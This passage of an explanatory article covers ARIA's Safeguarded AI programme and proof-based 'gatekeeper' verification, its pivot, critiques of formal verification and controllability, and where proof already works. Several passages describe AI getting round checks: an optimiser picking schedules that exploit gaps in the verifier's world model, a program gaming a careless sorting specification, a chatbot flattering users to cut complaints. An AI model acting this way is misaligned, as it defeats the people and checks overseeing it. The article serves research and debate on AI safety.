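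The engineers could claim a lower risk of harm if they had evidence that omitted hazards are usually harmless. If only one in 1,000 led to harm, the total risk would be 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or 11 in a million. But that evidence would have to come from outside the model, such as tests of the fuse that protects the transformer.

The guarantee can also weaken over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a model that has a fresh chance of at most ε of going wrong at each step. A plan with a proof then stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 per cent a day, the guaranteed minimum chance of a safe year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3 per cent. If the 1 per cent is instead the chance that something is permanently missing from the model, it stays the same over the year, while the proved limit on risk rises from one in a million a day to at most 365 in a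 million.

Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore monitor the system while it runs. If demand stops matching the model, a backup controller takes over and, in this case, stops all charging. Each certificate could also expire after a set time, so the verifier never has to predict far ahead. These measures work when the error can be detected before it causes damage. They would not help much with the 80 cars, which would push the load to 860 kW even with every battery idle.

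### From a gatekeeper to a toolkit

Dalrymple published the first thesis for ARIA's programme in February 2024 (*Safeguarded AI*, 2024) and became the programme's director. The plan was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) compared the intended level of assurance with that of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It also put the cost of balancing Britain's power grid at £7 billion in 2022/3 and argued that even a small improvement would save a lot of money.

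The programme had three lines of work. Mathematicians and programmers would create tools for checking proofs and languages for writing world models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's website, lists 22 projects on this theoretical work. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Applied teams would prepare to use the gatekeeper in real industries. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported nine such teams.

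ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed would soon arrive "by default", without a team of his own to develop them. He had already told colleagues that he would probably reject all the applicants, but he had not thought of stopping the selection until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it.

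ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applied projects on physical infrastructure. It had wanted these projects to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said this aim depended on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that the hypothesis had turned out to be false. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over from Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser.

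In May 2026 Ammann published a second thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. It repeats the point about the speed of progress and adds a political reason. The original programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, but timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The money for machine learning went to the proof tools. Ammann justifies these tools by arguing that AI now writes software much faster than people can check it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs, a job that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

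The applied work now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is also inviting more proposals, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million per team. ARIA wants these teams to work in eight-week sprints while a separate team attacks what they build. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

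ARIA gave these explanations itself, and neither shows that a gatekeeper can't work. Nobody built one, so the original idea remains untested. Faster progress in AI makes proofs easier to write, but they still need an accurate model of the grid and an agreed definition of harm.

### What the applied projects have produced

The first round of applied projects is continuing to its scheduled end, and ARIA may extend a few. One of them, SAGEflex, deals with a much larger version of the battery problem. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade, too many for a central computer to direct. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains many controllers together, could coordinate them. But grid operators have not adopted it because it has no safety guarantees.

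The project set out to create test problems of increasing difficulty and a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and then to make the platform work with ARIA's gatekeeper. Its page lists two main outputs from 2026. One is GradMAP, a method for coordinating large numbers of devices that accounts for network limits and uncertainty. The other is a way for AI data centres to steady the grid's frequency by limiting their processors' power use from moment to moment. Both may be useful control methods, but the list includes no gatekeeper or safety certificate. The project also originally aimed to tell the gatekeeper's developers what grid operators need, but ARIA has since cancelled the award that would have paid those developers.

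Another team, SAILS, works on the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. This is reasonable progress for a first round, but it doesn't yet show that a proof can make an AI safe enough to run a grid or deliver medicines.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

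Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its software engineers used a proof tool to show that its onboard programs were free of certain internal faults. The proof did not cover hardware faults, such as a broken transistor, or the landing itself. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses this as an example of how little a proof about software covers. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 per cent to 40.

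Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. To prove that a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effect on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation managed 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. When Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which implies about 1.4 million petabytes for the whole brain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

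One reader replied that Dickson had attacked an impossible version of the proposal, because proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse to make a fixed list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating bodies. The reply is fair for that machine, but Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious one that would assess the risk of any sequence, and Dickson's objection applies fully to it.

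Agustín Martinez Suñe, now ARIA's science and technology lead for the programme, objected to Dickson's claim that supporters expect a failure rate of zero. The specification can allow a small probability of harm, as the battery schedule does. That makes the goal more realistic, but it doesn't remove the 1 per cent doubt about the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They further argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, then somebody can build a model good enough to check it. This second reply is weaker, because a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way.

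People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could allow for any behaviour within a set instead of predicting what people will do. On the local grid, the modellers could let all 80 cars charge at any time. Demand could then reach 860 kW. If each of the 100 batteries can supply at most 3 kW, they could only reduce the load to 560 kW, so the verifier would have to reject every schedule. For it to approve one, the modellers would need to assume that drivers won't all charge at once, or fit a device that prevents it.

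### Writing down harm

A correct world model doesn't help if the specification leaves out something important. Suppose one household relies on its battery to run a breathing machine during power cuts. The AI could drain that battery to the bottom of its safe range every evening without breaking either requirement. The designer can add a reserve for that home, but only if somebody tells her about the machine.

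Writing a specification for a general assistant is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. The designer could use a substitute that is easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but the system may then reduce complaints without reducing harm, for example by flattering its users.

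Learning the specification from people's choices is also difficult, because different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, however many the system observes. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what people want. They add that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

The objection is strongest for systems that can influence their users. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asked how anyone would describe every way an AI might exploit human psychology, or write a requirement that forbids it. The reader also asked how much valuable work AI could do if people used it only for tasks they can formally verify.

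Someone also has to decide what standard a system must be proved to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk, and ARIA has sought social scientists to work on this question. In Amsterdam, a proof could have shown that Smart Check met the city's chosen definition of fairness, but not that this definition was the right one.

### Arguments that full control is impossible

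Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people can never fully control advanced AI. He imagined a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might stop at once in the middle of a motorway, wait for a safe place, or guess that she needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop. It might also ignore her and drive to a gym because exercise would do her good. Obeying a bad order could hurt her, but the car can protect her from one only by taking the decision away from her. Yampolskiy concluded that designers can trade safety for control but can't guarantee both.

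He also offered a short proof that no AI can obey every possible order. If an AI is given an order to disobey that same order, it would have to disobey the order to obey it. The conclusion is true, but engineers rarely need a machine that obeys every order. A battery controller can refuse a contradictory command and still keep the transformer within its limit.

Yampolskiy concedes that programmers can fully verify a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. He is concerned with the worst case, an AI far more intelligent than people that keeps improving itself. He demands complete certainty about such an AI because "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's survival is at stake. His argument therefore has little bearing on whether an AI could schedule batteries with tolerable risk.

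For the worst case, he cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that the simplest effective regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People can't model a mind much cleverer than their own, so he concludes that they can't regulate it. Guaranteed safe AI partly avoids this problem, since the verifier models the grid instead of the AI that proposes the schedule.

A very capable AI would, however, make gaps in the world model more dangerous. An AI that searches millions of schedules for the cheapest one that passes may select schedules that exploit those gaps, whereas the error sum treats an omitted hazard as a matter of chance. Suppose the model ignores the heat that builds up in a cable over several hours. If overheating the cable saves money, the search will favour schedules that do it, and the verifier will approve them. This is a good reason to assume, as the sum does, that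 any omitted hazard leads to harm.

A 1953 proof by the mathematician Henry Rice also limits the verifier itself. It shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has some given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program will ever overload the transformer. For any program P that has no connection to the grid, we could write a second program that runs P and then, if P finishes, overloads the transformer. The second program is unsafe exactly when P finishes, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

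Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right about all programs. A verifier can avoid the problem by rejecting any program it can't prove safe, though it will then reject some safe ones. Programmers can also write code that is easy to check, such as a loop that runs exactly 48 times and so always finishes. The battery schedule is a list of 4,800 numbers rather than a program, so the verifier only has to test them against the model. The theorem matters more for an agent that writes and runs new programs as it works. Nobody can check all of those in advance, so the verifier would have to examine each one before the agent ran it.

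### Where proof already works

Proof works best on software because people designed the rules that software follows. A programming language has a written definition, so the model can be nearly complete and the specification can be exact. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can access. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code did what their specification required. HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, later put software of this kind into real vehicles, including a helicopter, where it withstood attacks by people hired to break in.

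The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and the effort has usually grown quickly with the size of the program. ARIA hopes that AI will reduce this effort. AI suits the work because a small trusted program checks every step of a proof, so if the AI invents a step, the checker rejects it and only time is lost. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which researchers trained a neural network to add numbers. An automatic tool then turned what the network had learned into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

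Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof is also harder for an AI to cheat on than a set of tests, because it must cover every case. The AI can still exploit a careless specification. If a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list but requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets that requirement. Ammann expects people to spend more of their time checking specifications as AI takes over the proofs.

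Dalrymple's favoured demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet rather than dedicated wires. A proof could show that the firewall passes only messages signed with the right key. It would not protect against a stolen key or an operator who signs a dangerous command. Attackers have shown that hardware faults can also defeat verified software. Dickson points out that the owner still has to establish that the installed device matches the one described in the proof.

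Such a firewall could protect a substation from some of the AI agents that now break into other people's computers. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software but warns that it is no substitute for making AI itself safe. If a power company put an AI agent in its own control room, the firewall would let the agent's messages through because they would carry a valid key.
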